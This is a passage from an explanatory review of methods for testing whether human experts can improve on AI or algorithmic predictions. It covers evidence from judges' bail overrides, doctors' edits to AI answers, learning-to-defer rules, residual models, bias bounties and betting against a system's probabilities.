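The forecasting systems behind these results are outdated. The retailer's software did worse than assuming that sales would stay the same. The study is good evidence about how people edit forecasts, but not about whether planners could correct a modern system.

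### Overrides that change the outcome

Sales forecasts are fairly easy to check, because the actual sales figures become available regardless of what the planner wrote. Bail decisions are harder to check. If a judge overrules an algorithm that recommended release, the defendant stays in jail and can't miss a court date, so nobody finds out whether the judge was right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied this problem in a large mid-Atlantic American city. A points-based score rated each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again, and judges could override its recommendation. Strict judges see less misconduct among the people they release, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest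 scores.

The judge will have detained some of those 70, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many defendants similar to those strict judges detained. The researchers used these cases to estimate the missing outcomes. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

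They found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. So the algorithm wasn't efficient relative to the 10% who beat it, although a city that looked only at the average would have had good reason to ban overrides.

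The better judges probably had private information. They used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues, but they outperformed a second algorithm that the researchers trained to predict their decisions from those facts. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The city's algorithm was a simple checklist, used from 2016 to early 2020, so even the better judges might have less to add to a current AI system.

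College advisers pose a similar problem, because their advice is supposed to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* used records from Georgia State University, where five advisers logged which of 20 kinds of action they took at each meeting, such as recommending a timetable. The researchers adapted ExpertTest by pairing students with similar records and swapping the advisers' actions between them, instead of swapping forecasts. They also looked for actions that predicted worse results, since a good adviser spends time on students likely to struggle.

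Five of the 20 kinds of action passed, and these made up 67% of the actions taken. Three of the five, including advice about slow progress towards a degree, predicted lower grades.

This is weaker evidence of expertise than the emergency-room result. The advice may have changed the grades, and a student who asks for help with next term's timetable was probably coming back anyway. The researchers prove that no one can settle the matter from records of students, actions and outcomes without further assumptions. They also matched students on facts from enrolment, such as school grades, so an adviser could have passed the test just by looking at last term's marks, which an algorithm could also use. The 67% counts every use of an action that passed the test, whether or not the adviser knew anything special about that student.

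### Doctors who see an AI's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published from January 2020 to June 2023, so the results predate current models. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

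The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They beat the people by 0.46 where the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

One group of experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. The drop from 73% to 69% on hotel reviews shows that people's changes made the AI's answers worse when applied in full, but the changes may still have contained some information.

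Medical trials with newer models have mostly found the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors did better with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Doctors who had the AI's opinion didn't clearly do better than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 644 times, or 87.5%. The doctors' final answers corrected 31 of the AI's 92 mistakes but were wrong in 67 cases where the AI was right.

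The doctors' disagreement was still informative. Where a doctor's first answer matched the AI's, the AI was right at least 91% of the time. Where they differed, it was right at most 78% of the time. If the AI had claimed 87.5% confidence in every answer, the doctors could have identified which answers deserved less. But they usually couldn't supply a better answer. When they disagreed with the AI, it was right 171 times and the doctor 48 times. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model well behind the current best, so these figures probably overstate how often doctors would catch a leading system's mistakes.

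Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, later updated) tested a stronger model on a more open-ended task in *First, do NOHARM*. They asked 101 American generalist doctors to write treatment plans for cases that other doctors had referred to specialists. For each case, they randomly assigned the doctor to use conventional resources, GPT-5.4 or anything they liked. Doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below leading models alone. Those who used the AI exchanged only 1.8 messages with it on average, and often left out good suggestions it had made.

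If the doctors had added every GPT-5.4 suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it. This suggests the doctors' plans contained useful steps the model hadn't mentioned. But a model answering a couple of brief questions may leave out steps it would include if asked for a full plan. To test efficiency, the researchers would need to give doctors the model's best complete plan and score each change the doctors make.

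Letting doctors edit freely may also be a poor way to use what they know. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases in which combined diagnoses from doctors and AI models were more accurate than those of either group alone.

Comparable experiments in forecasting are harder to find. Byun and Wilder, for example, combined existing human and AI forecasts, so nobody in their study edited a model's forecast.

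### How edits can mislead testers

People who see an estimate before making their own tend to stay close to it. This is called anchoring, and it can make experts' edits too small to show what they know. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI kept their own in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. To measure anchoring, testers can have experts record their own estimates first in a random half of cases and see whether their corrections are better. In a simulation, testers can also plant errors in the AI's answers. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with explanatory pictures.

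Experts may follow a system's recommendation to protect themselves from blame, not only because they are anchored to it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, apparently because judges risked less blame for them. Testers can ask judges for a private risk estimate alongside the official decision. If the recommendation changes the decision but not the estimate, the judge probably hasn't changed their mind about the risk.

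**Editing to look useful.** Fildes and Goodwin report that some planners seemed to make tiny changes as a "calling card", to show they were doing their job. The food manufacturer's planners changed 91% of their forecasts. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings edit more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the rest with little scrutiny. Testers can check for this by shuffling the order of the cases. If people edit early cases more but the extra edits don't improve accuracy, some of those edits are probably for show.

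Public attention can distort overrides too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates barely changed. Comparing edits made under scrutiny with edits made in private would show whether the same problem occurs elsewhere.

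An expert who edits the system's estimate may have information the system lacked. For example, a doctor who reviews a morning estimate in the afternoon may have seen a new blood test. The doctor's edit then reflects the value of the test rather than a mistake in the original estimate. Testers should timestamp everything and run the system again with the new result. If its estimate moves as far as the doctor's did, the doctor added only the test result. Testers should report information the system can never receive, such as the patient's manner, as real private information.

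**A few bad editors can make the edits look harmful overall.** Suppose ten doctors make the same number of edits. Eight of them lower squared error by 0.002 and two raise it by 0.012. Average error across all the edits rises by 0.0008, even though most of the doctors can correct the system. Testers should score each person separately on early cases, then check whether those who did well keep doing well on later ones.

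### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a famous example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given evening, but you learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, because broken legs are so rare that its data may contain no examples of them, while anyone can see that the professor is now unlikely to go.

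Real experts do come across "broken-leg" cases, where they learn an important fact that the system lacks. One of the Georgia State advisers learned that a student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, which nothing in the student's records indicated. The adviser worked out a timetable with classrooms close together.

People too often think they have found an exception like the broken leg. Suppose that over 1,000 evenings, the professor has a broken leg on two, and an observer rightly lowers the forecast from 90% to 2%. The professor stays at home both times, so these overrides reduce total squared error by about 1.6. The same observer also lowers the forecast to 50% on 50 evenings when the professor seems tired, although 90% is still correct. Those overrides add about 8 to the expected total, so the observer makes the forecasts worse overall. The formula still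 isn't efficient relative to this observer, because overriding it only for the broken leg would have improved the forecasts.

Fildes and Goodwin saw the same temptation among planners, who could come up with an explanation for every change in a sales graph, including the random ones. Experts should therefore write down before the test which kinds of facts would justify an override, and testers should score overrides based on those facts separately from the rest.

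## Learned deferral and models of the system's errors

Experts who override a system choose which cases to change, and they often choose badly. A learning algorithm can make that choice instead. It compares the experts' and the system's past answers with outcomes to find the kinds of case where the experts do better, then sends new cases of those kinds to them. Other algorithms predict the system's errors without involving experts. Both kinds can find errors that nobody had noticed, but only the first tests human expertise.

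### The objective

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer* as an extension of an older method in which a model can decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time. That penalty doesn't depend on who answers instead. For example, if a model is bad at recognising a form of melanoma that has no pigment, the older method would pass those cases to a doctor even if the doctor is worse at them than the model.

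In learning to defer, the penalty is the person's own error. Write r(x) = 1 if the rule sends case x to the expert and 0 if it keeps the system's answer. Training looks for the rule with the lowest average of

**(1 − r(x)) · (system's error) + r(x) · (expert's error + cost of asking)**

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that when answers are either right or wrong and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is more likely than the system to be right. Applying the rule requires knowing in which kinds of case the expert's knowledge helps, but not what that knowledge is.

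### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 new cases and an expert is right in 850. A rule fitted on older cases defers 150 of the new ones to the expert.

| | Cases | System right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 150 | 105 | 120 |
| Kept | 850 | 795 | 730 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 850 |

The pair is right in 795 + 120 = 915 cases, which beats either alone.

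A perfect rule would defer every case that the system gets wrong and the expert gets right. If the expert is right in 60 of the system's 100 errors, the ceiling is 960, and the rule above has captured a quarter of the possible gain. But a perfect rule needs hindsight, so a high ceiling is weak evidence of expertise. On yes-or-no questions, someone tossing a coin would be right in about half of the system's errors, which puts the ceiling at about 950. A real rule could gain by deferring to the coin only where the system is right less than half the time.

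If the gain of 15 is too large to be luck, the expert does better than the system on a group of cases that the rule can pick out beforehand, so the system is not efficient relative to an expert who has the rule. The expert may still know very little about individual cases. If the right answer is "no" in 120 of the 150 deferred cases, anyone who always said "no" would have done just as well. Testers can check this by replacing the expert's answers with the most common outcome among similar past cases.

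### Training the rule

The simplest method trains one model to predict whether the system will be right and another to predict whether the expert will be, then defers to whichever has the better chance. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier and the rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert finds hard. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and minimise

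**−log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of "defer")**

where the second term counts only if the expert was right.

They tested this on small images, with an expert simulated from labels that online workers had given. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the pair was right 96.3% of the time, with about half of the images deferred to the expert. When deferral was instead decided by comparing separately trained predictions, the pair was right 95.1% of the time, so a tester who tried just that method would have concluded that the pair was no better than the expert.

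However, joint training is the wrong choice for an efficiency test because it changes the system. A *two-stage* method trains only the rule and leaves the existing system unchanged, so it tests the system people use.

Training gets harder with several experts. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, explain that the standard method treats each expert as one more possible answer. If six of eight experts get a training case right, that case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training neglects the hard ones, where the choice of who answers matters most. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) examines the poor fit that can result. Rewarding only one correct expert per case avoids the problem but penalises the other correct experts, and the learned deferral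 rule can end up ignoring an expert who specialises in rare cases.

Montreuil and colleagues separately estimate each expert's chance of being right. Among the methods they compared, only theirs remained stable as they added experts, preserved rare specialists and beat the classifier working alone on all three real datasets. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?*, by most of the same researchers, lets the rule send one case to several experts.

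These methods also need many expert labels. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) compared a standard trained rule with a simpler one that needs no training and used 1,500 expert labels. Even with pre-training, the trained rule needed between 11,400 and 17,700 labels to beat the simpler one reliably. A test in which a few doctors each review a few hundred cases would produce far fewer labels than that.

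### Simulated experts and real radiologists

Most deferral research uses simulated experts, so its gains are evidence about algorithms, not people. In one experiment by Madras and colleagues, which involved predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the simulated decision-maker knew which of them went on to reoffend violently, something no judge could know. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection benchmark with 300 test scenarios, also uses synthetic experts, and recommends using real human predictions where available.

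Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) believe that *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* is the first test of learned deferral on medical images that real doctors had read. They used 324 chest X-rays and 14 conditions, and pooled the answers of up to ten radiologists per image. The AI was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists who had seen the AI's output 92.3%. A classic two-stage deferral rule reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the rule could also choose radiologists who had seen the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

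If that figure holds up, radiologists can correct this AI on cases that a rule can identify beforehand. But the figure is surprisingly high and needs replication. A version of the rule that used only the condition in question, and not the X-ray, also reached 97.5%. It could only choose a type of reader for each condition. If that helps so much, the classic rule should have gained something too, because the AI and the unaided radiologists were each better on some conditions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classic rule overfitted a fairly small dataset, but choosing between two readers for 14 conditions leaves little room for overfitting.

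The classic rule did beat the better of the AI and the radiologists on two larger datasets, by 4.0 and 1.3 percentage points. But the researchers simulated the AI on those datasets by flipping correct answers at a different rate for each condition, so the rule found differences that they had built in.

### Why no gain is weak evidence

A deferral rule can fail to improve on the system even when the experts could correct many of its errors. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, the simulated expert was perfect on some types of image, yet an earlier training method learned never to defer. The classifier had fit its training images so closely that it looked almost perfect on them, while the expert still made mistakes. Testers should therefore fit the rule on cases that weren't in the system's training data. *Who Should Predict?*, by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, shows more generally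 that earlier methods can fail to find an accurate human–AI pairing even when one exists.

Even the best possible deferral rule can miss useful knowledge, because it uses either the system's estimate or the expert's in each case and never combines them. Suppose the best combination gives the expert's estimates a weight of 0.3 in every group of cases. Replacing the system's estimates with the expert's would reduce accuracy in every group, so the best rule would never defer. The system still wouldn't be efficient, because combining its estimates with the expert's would improve them.

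*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn while in use but get human feedback only on the cases they defer. If such a system starts out deferring no cases involving children, it may never discover that doctors handle those cases better than it does. Sending a small random sample of all cases to the experts avoids this.

Results also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose reliability changes through fatigue or bias, and *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that deferral gets worse when the mix of cases changes.

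### Residual models

A *residual model* predicts the system's signed error from facts available beforehand. Testers fit it on past cases and freeze it. They then add its predictions to the system's estimates for new cases and check whether the squared error falls. The regressions on errors described earlier are simple residual models. More flexible ones, such as decision trees, can find patterns that depend on several facts at once.

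Suppose a system predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. A residual model fitted on last year's records predicts that patients admitted on a Friday will stay 1.2 days longer than the system says, and that everyone else will stay 0.3 days less. This year's patients then give these results:

| Patients | Share | Predicted error (days) | Actual average error (days) | Change in mean squared error after correction |
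|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted on Friday | 20% | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.48 |
| Everyone else | 80% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.03 |

Overall, the correction lowers the mean squared error by 0.12. The model's two corrections had the right signs but were too large. This is common, because a search through past data tends to pick out patterns exaggerated by chance. Applying two thirds of each correction would have lowered the error by 0.16, though testers would need another set of cases to confirm that fraction.

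The residual model shows that the system can be improved, and that it isn't efficient relative to anyone with the records and the software to fit such a model. It doesn't show that the ward staff could have improved it, because nobody asked them what they knew. They may well know that few patients go home at weekends.

Mi and colleagues' program predicts a language model's mistakes from the probability the model assigns to each word of its input, so it also doesn't need people to judge where the model will fail. In one example, it put the chance of a mistake at 81%, and the model answered wrong. The questions had only two possible answers, such as literal or figurative, so if the program's 81% predictions are reliable, switching the model's answer in those cases would be right 81% of the time.

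### Multicalibration audits

Auditors can also look for groups in which the system's errors don't average out. A system is *multicalibrated* for a collection of groups if its probabilities are calibrated within each group as well as overall. Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy. A model can satisfy multiaccuracy for a group such as children even if its low estimates for them are too low and its high estimates are too high.

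Such groups were previously used to find out what experts could add within them. An audit needs only estimates, outcomes and some facts about each case. A residual model can do the searching, as long as its inputs include the system's estimate.

Passing an audit means little unless the auditors say which groups they searched. An audit by age and sex would miss the Friday patients. But searching more groups produces more false alarms. With 50 groups and ten probability bands, there are 500 checks, and about 25 would fail at the 5% level by chance. Auditors should therefore confirm each suspicious group on new cases.

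### Certificates of suboptimality

Testers can invite anyone to propose groups instead of choosing the groups themselves. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, borrow the idea from software companies that pay outsiders to find bugs. A participant submits one rule that picks out a group of cases and another that answers them. If those answers are better than the system's on that group, the two rules together are a *certificate of suboptimality*.

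The overall gain is the group's share of cases times the improvement within the group. For example, cutting the error rate from 30% to 20% in a group that makes up 10% of cases lowers the overall error rate by 1 percentage point.

Participants have to supply a rule that defines the group, because anyone can collect individual mistakes after the fact. They also have to supply better answers, because some groups, such as blurry photographs, are hard for everybody, and a high error rate on them doesn't prove that anyone could do better.

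When the organisers accept a certificate, they use its answers for the group it covers and keep the old system for everything else. The new answers may undo an earlier fix where two groups overlap. The organisers therefore also check whether any previous version did better on each earlier group and, if one did, restore that version for that group.

The process has to end, because if the system starts with a 28% error rate and every accepted change lowers it by at least 1 point, there can be at most 28 changes. When it ends, either no improvement of that size exists or no participant can find one. This is close to efficiency relative to the participants, but only for corrections that use the recorded data. For example, a doctor can't submit a correction for patients who look frightened unless somebody has recorded how the patients looked.

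Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the idea on 83 students in 36 teams, using American census data. One of the most successful teams had 15 changes accepted and cut the error rate from 27.96% to 16.68%. But the first two changes, one for men and one for women, had already cut it to 16.98%. Together these covered everyone, so the team had mostly replaced a poor model with a better one. The other 13 changes, such as one for estate agents and one for office clerks, together lowered the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

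Nearly all of the most successful teams combined their own ideas with automated searches, and they did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. This suggests that people contributed something, but it doesn't show how much they knew about the model's errors, because even when a student thought of the group, a learning algorithm usually supplied the better answers.

### Keeping submissions from overfitting the check

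Participants can cheat, even unintentionally, if the organisers check every submission on the same held-back data and publish exact scores. Someone could submit a thousand random variations, keep the ones that happened to score well and combine them. The combination would score well on the held-back data but be useless on new cases. The class trial had no protection against this, so some of the last 0.3 points may not be real.

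The full framework tells participants only whether the organisers have accepted a submission. The organisers pick a target gain ε, accept a submission if its measured gain is at least three quarters of ε, and stop once they have accepted more than 2/ε submissions. Participants learn about the held-back data only from a string of answers that are nearly all "rejected". There are few enough possible strings for the organisers to allow for every one of them in advance. They need

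**n ≥ 65 · ln(2U/δ) / ε³**

held-back cases, where U is the maximum number of submissions and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee is that every accepted submission has a true gain of at least ε/2, and that no rejected one has a gain of ε or more.

The required number of cases, n, grows slowly with the number of submissions, and in that sense Globus-Harris and colleagues are fair to say that a relatively small dataset is enough. But n is huge. For a target of 2 percentage points, 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 86 million cases. A million submissions would take 142 million. Adding random noise to the check would cut these figures about sevenfold, but that is still far more cases than most testers have. The formula covers the worst case, so a real bounty might need far fewer, but using fewer would lose the guarantee.

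Where outcomes keep arriving, a simpler method is for the organisers to lock each submission and score it only on cases that come in afterwards, since nobody can tune a rule to outcomes that don't exist yet. About 50 of 1,000 useless rules would still pass a test at the 5% level by luck, so the organisers should use a later batch to retest the rules that pass.

### Limiting the search to what people know

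Testers can make a residual model test human knowledge by restricting its inputs. They let it use the system's estimate and the experts' judgements, but none of the other facts about the case. They then compare it with models that have different inputs. Suppose a hospital asks its nurses whether each patient will stay longer or shorter than the system predicts, and gets these results on new patients:

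| Inputs to the residual model | Mean squared error after correction |
|---|---|
| No correction | 9.00 |
| System's estimate | 8.90 |
| System's estimate and nurses' judgements | 8.75 |
| System's estimate and all recorded facts | 8.60 |
| All of these | 8.58 |

The nurses' judgements lower the error from 8.90 to 8.75, so the system isn't efficient relative to them. But once a model has made full use of the records, their judgements lower the error by only 0.02. If the hospital can update the system, doing so may help more than asking the nurses about every patient.

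Alur and colleagues prove that their guarantee for groups that no model can split also holds when the judgements are written notes rather than numbers, provided the model that turns the notes into predictions is close to calibrated.

Alternatively, experts can write rules before they see any outcomes, such as "patients admitted on a Friday will stay longer than the system predicts". The residual model then estimates only the size of each correction. If Friday patients appear to stay for less time than predicted, the testers should set that correction to zero, because reversing it would credit the experts with something the algorithm found. The testers should also limit how many rules each expert can submit, because if the algorithm can pick the best of 500, the result will depend mostly on its selection rather than on the expert's knowledge.

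Testers can also start from groups of cases where an unrestricted residual model has found a pattern in the system's errors. They describe these groups to experts who haven't seen the results, mix in decoy groups where the system's errors average zero, and ask which way the system errs in each. If the nurses say "too low" for Friday patients and "no view" for the decoys, they could have corrected the error themselves.

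## Betting against the system

Experts who think they know where a system goes wrong can also bet against it, using its probabilities as prices. If the system gives an event a 70% chance, anyone can pay 70 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the event happens, or 30 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. If the system is efficient relative to these experts, none of their strategies makes money on average. If an expert turns one dollar into twenty, that is strong evidence that the system is not efficient relative to them.

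Someone who buys c contracts at price f makes a profit of c · (y − f), which is the product in the efficiency formula. A direction test is in effect a series of equal-sized bets. Betting also lets experts risk more when they are more confident and reinvest their winnings.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) treats any probability forecast as an offer to bet. If you doubt a weather forecaster, you can start with a dollar and bet each day at the forecaster's odds on whatever they chose to predict, never risking more than you have. If you have $1,000 after a year or two, you have made a convincing case against the forecaster. The money can be real or imaginary, as long as you declare each bet before the outcome.

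### How fast the stake grows

As before, p is the system's probability and q is the expert's. To make their money grow fastest over many bets, an expert who trusts q sizes each bet so that it multiplies their wealth by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If the system's probability is 70% and the expert's is 80%, the expert spends a third of their money on 70-cent contracts. Their wealth then rises by 14% if the event happens and falls by a third if it doesn't.

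Because these factors multiply, their logarithms add. If such events really happen with frequency π, the average growth per bet is

**π · ln(q/p) + (1 − π) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))**

This is largest when q equals π. The table shows what happens when the system says 70%:

| True frequency | Expert bets as if it were | Share of wealth spent | Growth per bet | Typical number of bets to reach twentyfold |
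|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1/3 | 0.026 | 116 |
| 80% | 75% | 1/6 | 0.019 | 160 |
| 75% | 75% | 1/6 | 0.006 | about 490 |
| 75% | 80% | 1/3 | −0.001 | none, because the stake shrinks |

The last column is ln 20 (about 3.0) divided by the growth rate. The actual number of bets varies a lot with luck. An expert in the first row has roughly a 60% chance of reaching twentyfold within 116 bets.

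In the last row, the expert is right that the system's forecast is too low, but loses money by overestimating the error. The sales planners who raised forecasts twice as much as they should have would have had the same problem. A bettor's loss is therefore weak evidence that a system is efficient, and Shafer recommends trying a different bet next time. Betting too little costs much less than betting too much, so experts who are unsure should stake less.

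They can also split their money beforehand, betting half as if the truth were 75% and half as if it were 80%. The total has grown at least twentyfold once either half has grown fortyfold. If the truth is 80%, that typically takes at most 143 bets instead of 116.

Metaculus's scores use the same logarithm, so the professionals' lead of 1.25 points over the bots in spring 2026 is a growth rate of 0.0125 per question. If every question had been yes-or-no, professionals betting at the bots' odds would typically have needed about 240 questions to multiply their money by 20, but the contest had only 99.

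### Watching the results come in

If the system's probabilities are right, the chance that a bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. To see why, suppose every bettor starts with a dollar and stops on reaching $20. All the bets are fair, so the bettors' average wealth stays at a dollar. No bettor's wealth can fall below zero, so if more than one bettor in 20 reached $20, the average would be more than a dollar.

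Testers can therefore look at the results after every outcome, stop whenever they like, or carry on because the results look promising. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, but people do it anyway. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a simulation with two equally accurate forecasters. A tester who ran a standard 5% test at four points during 600 forecasts found a false difference 12% of the time.

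Testers need more cases if they want to be free to stop at any time. If they fixed the number of cases in advance and used the z-score from the direction test, they would need about 75 cases instead of 116 to have a 60% chance of detecting the error in the first row.

Henzi and Ziegel also show that the odds determine which claim the bets test. Bets at the system's own probability test whether that probability is right. To test whether the expert has a better Brier score, the bets have to be at a probability halfway between the two forecasts. Suppose the system says 70%, the expert says 80% and the truth is 74%. The system is closer, so nobody can profit by paying 75 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. But someone who buys cautiously at 70 cents will make money, because the system's forecast is still too low.

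Testers must also choose between testing every case and testing the average. Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good as the other *every* time, given what people knew. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, object that people rarely believe this of two unrelated forecasters, so disproving it may surprise nobody. They instead test which forecaster is better on average, and found that betting odds beat the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts over 25,165 baseball games. The stricter, every-case hypothesis is the right one for efficiency, because a single group of cases that experts can identify is enough to refute it. A twentyfold gain doesn't measure how large the errors are, so testers should also report the improvement in the Brier score.

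### Running the bets

Experts should be able to take either side of a bet at the system's exact probability. Suppose the system estimates 70% but sells a contract that pays $1 if the event happens for 72 cents and buys it for 68. Nobody can then expect to profit from an error smaller than 2 points.

Some markets use an automated dealer that raises the price as people buy. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a common formula for this in a simulated market. The formula sets the total cost of all contracts sold at b · ln(e^(yes/b) + e^(no/b)), where "yes" and "no" are the numbers sold on each side. With b = 100 and a starting price of 70 cents, someone who buys 50 contracts pays $37.44 and moves the price to 79 cents. This is a good way to collect opinions, but it makes the test of the system less clear, because the next expert is betting against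 the system and the first expert combined.

If the system can change its estimate when an expert bets against it, it may absorb what the expert knows. The test then shows whether people can still profit from a system that updates on their bets, not whether the system needed their information. An expert could also place a small misleading bet to move the estimate, then a large one on the other side. The simplest approach is to freeze the estimates and test an updating version separately.

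**How much experts can stake.** Experts who stake everything and lose can't bet again, however much they learn later. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on strategies that avoid it. Capping each bet, such as at a third of the expert's wealth, prevents it. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, complains that there are endlessly many possible betting scores and that Shafer needs real examples in which the choice follows from the study's aims. That criticism is fair when statisticians invent bets on someone's behalf, but it matters less when real experts choose their own stakes.

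**Separate or pooled accounts.** If ten experts have separate accounts and the system's probabilities are right, the chance that at least one account grows twentyfold could be as high as 50%. The chance that the average of the ten accounts grows twentyfold is still at most 5%. But if only one expert knows anything and the other nine lose all their money, that expert's account has to grow 200-fold to bring the average to twentyfold, which typically takes 206 bets in the first row of the table. A shared account works better if the experts can talk first and let whoever knows most decide the stake.

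**Overlapping bets.** The 5% limit assumes that each bet is fair given the outcomes so far. Suppose the system gives a party a 50% chance of winning each of two elections on the same night, and the party always wins both or loses both. If testers let a bettor count the two wins as successive doublings, someone who knows nothing will turn $1 into $4 half the time and lose it otherwise, for an average of $2. Testers should make the bettor divide the money between the elections. When outcomes take three days to arrive, Henzi and Ziegel's method amounts to rotating bets among three accounts and averaging them, though this makes errors harder to detect.

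### Why profit in public markets is weaker evidence

To test whether an AI system is efficient relative to people, the system would have to publish its own probabilities and let people bet at those odds. Trading on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket instead tests the market's prices, which are inefficient relative to the AI if the AI makes money there.

A trading profit is hard to interpret, even as evidence about people's forecasts. The price reflects the views of many traders, some of them other AI systems, and the person who loses the bet may know very little. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most participants end up competing against professional traders. A trader can profit by beating those participants without beating experts.

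Fees can also hide errors. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), Kalshi charges a trader who accepts an existing offer 7% of price × (1 − price), or about 1.5 cents on a 70-cent contract. If the true chance is 71%, the price is wrong, but nobody can expect to profit by accepting the offer. Profits also depend on trading skill. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an AI's forecasts the same and found that better rules for choosing and sizing bets improved the results, though its sample was modest. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing an AI's Brier score with the market price's, as Dominus did with ForecastBench entries. Testers can also regress outcomes on prices and forecasts.

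Selection is also a problem, because winners are more likely than losers to come forward. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, Jia and Sun (2026) examined 1,541,104 Polymarket accounts and found that 69% had lost money, while the top 1% of profitable accounts made 89% of the profits. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from the November 2026 elections.

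By Ville's result, if all of those 1.5 million accounts had bet at fair odds, as many as 77,000 could have multiplied their money twentyfold at some point by luck. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) also points out that one person can run several accounts. That person could then show people only the best one.

Links between events make lucky traders look even more skilled. The false discovery rate is the average share of supposedly skilled traders who were only lucky. In Jia and Sun's simulations, it was between 12.5% and 39.4% for a test that didn't account for these links, and about 0.5% for a test that accounted for them correctly.

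### AI traders' records in 2026

In Alexander's July article, a founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. At fair odds, the chance of multiplying a stake by 57,000 through luck is at most 1 in 57,000. That would rule out luck for a trader named beforehand, but among 1.5 million accounts, luck could produce as many as 27 such winners. Skill is still the more likely explanation, since few people bet aggressively enough to have any chance of such a gain, but the article gives no trading record to check.

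The founder also said that the AI couldn't do it again, because it had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. Alexander suggests that a person might need hours to find one mispriced contract, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. If so, the profit shows that the AI was fast and thorough, but it may not show that the AI knew anything a careful person couldn't have worked out.

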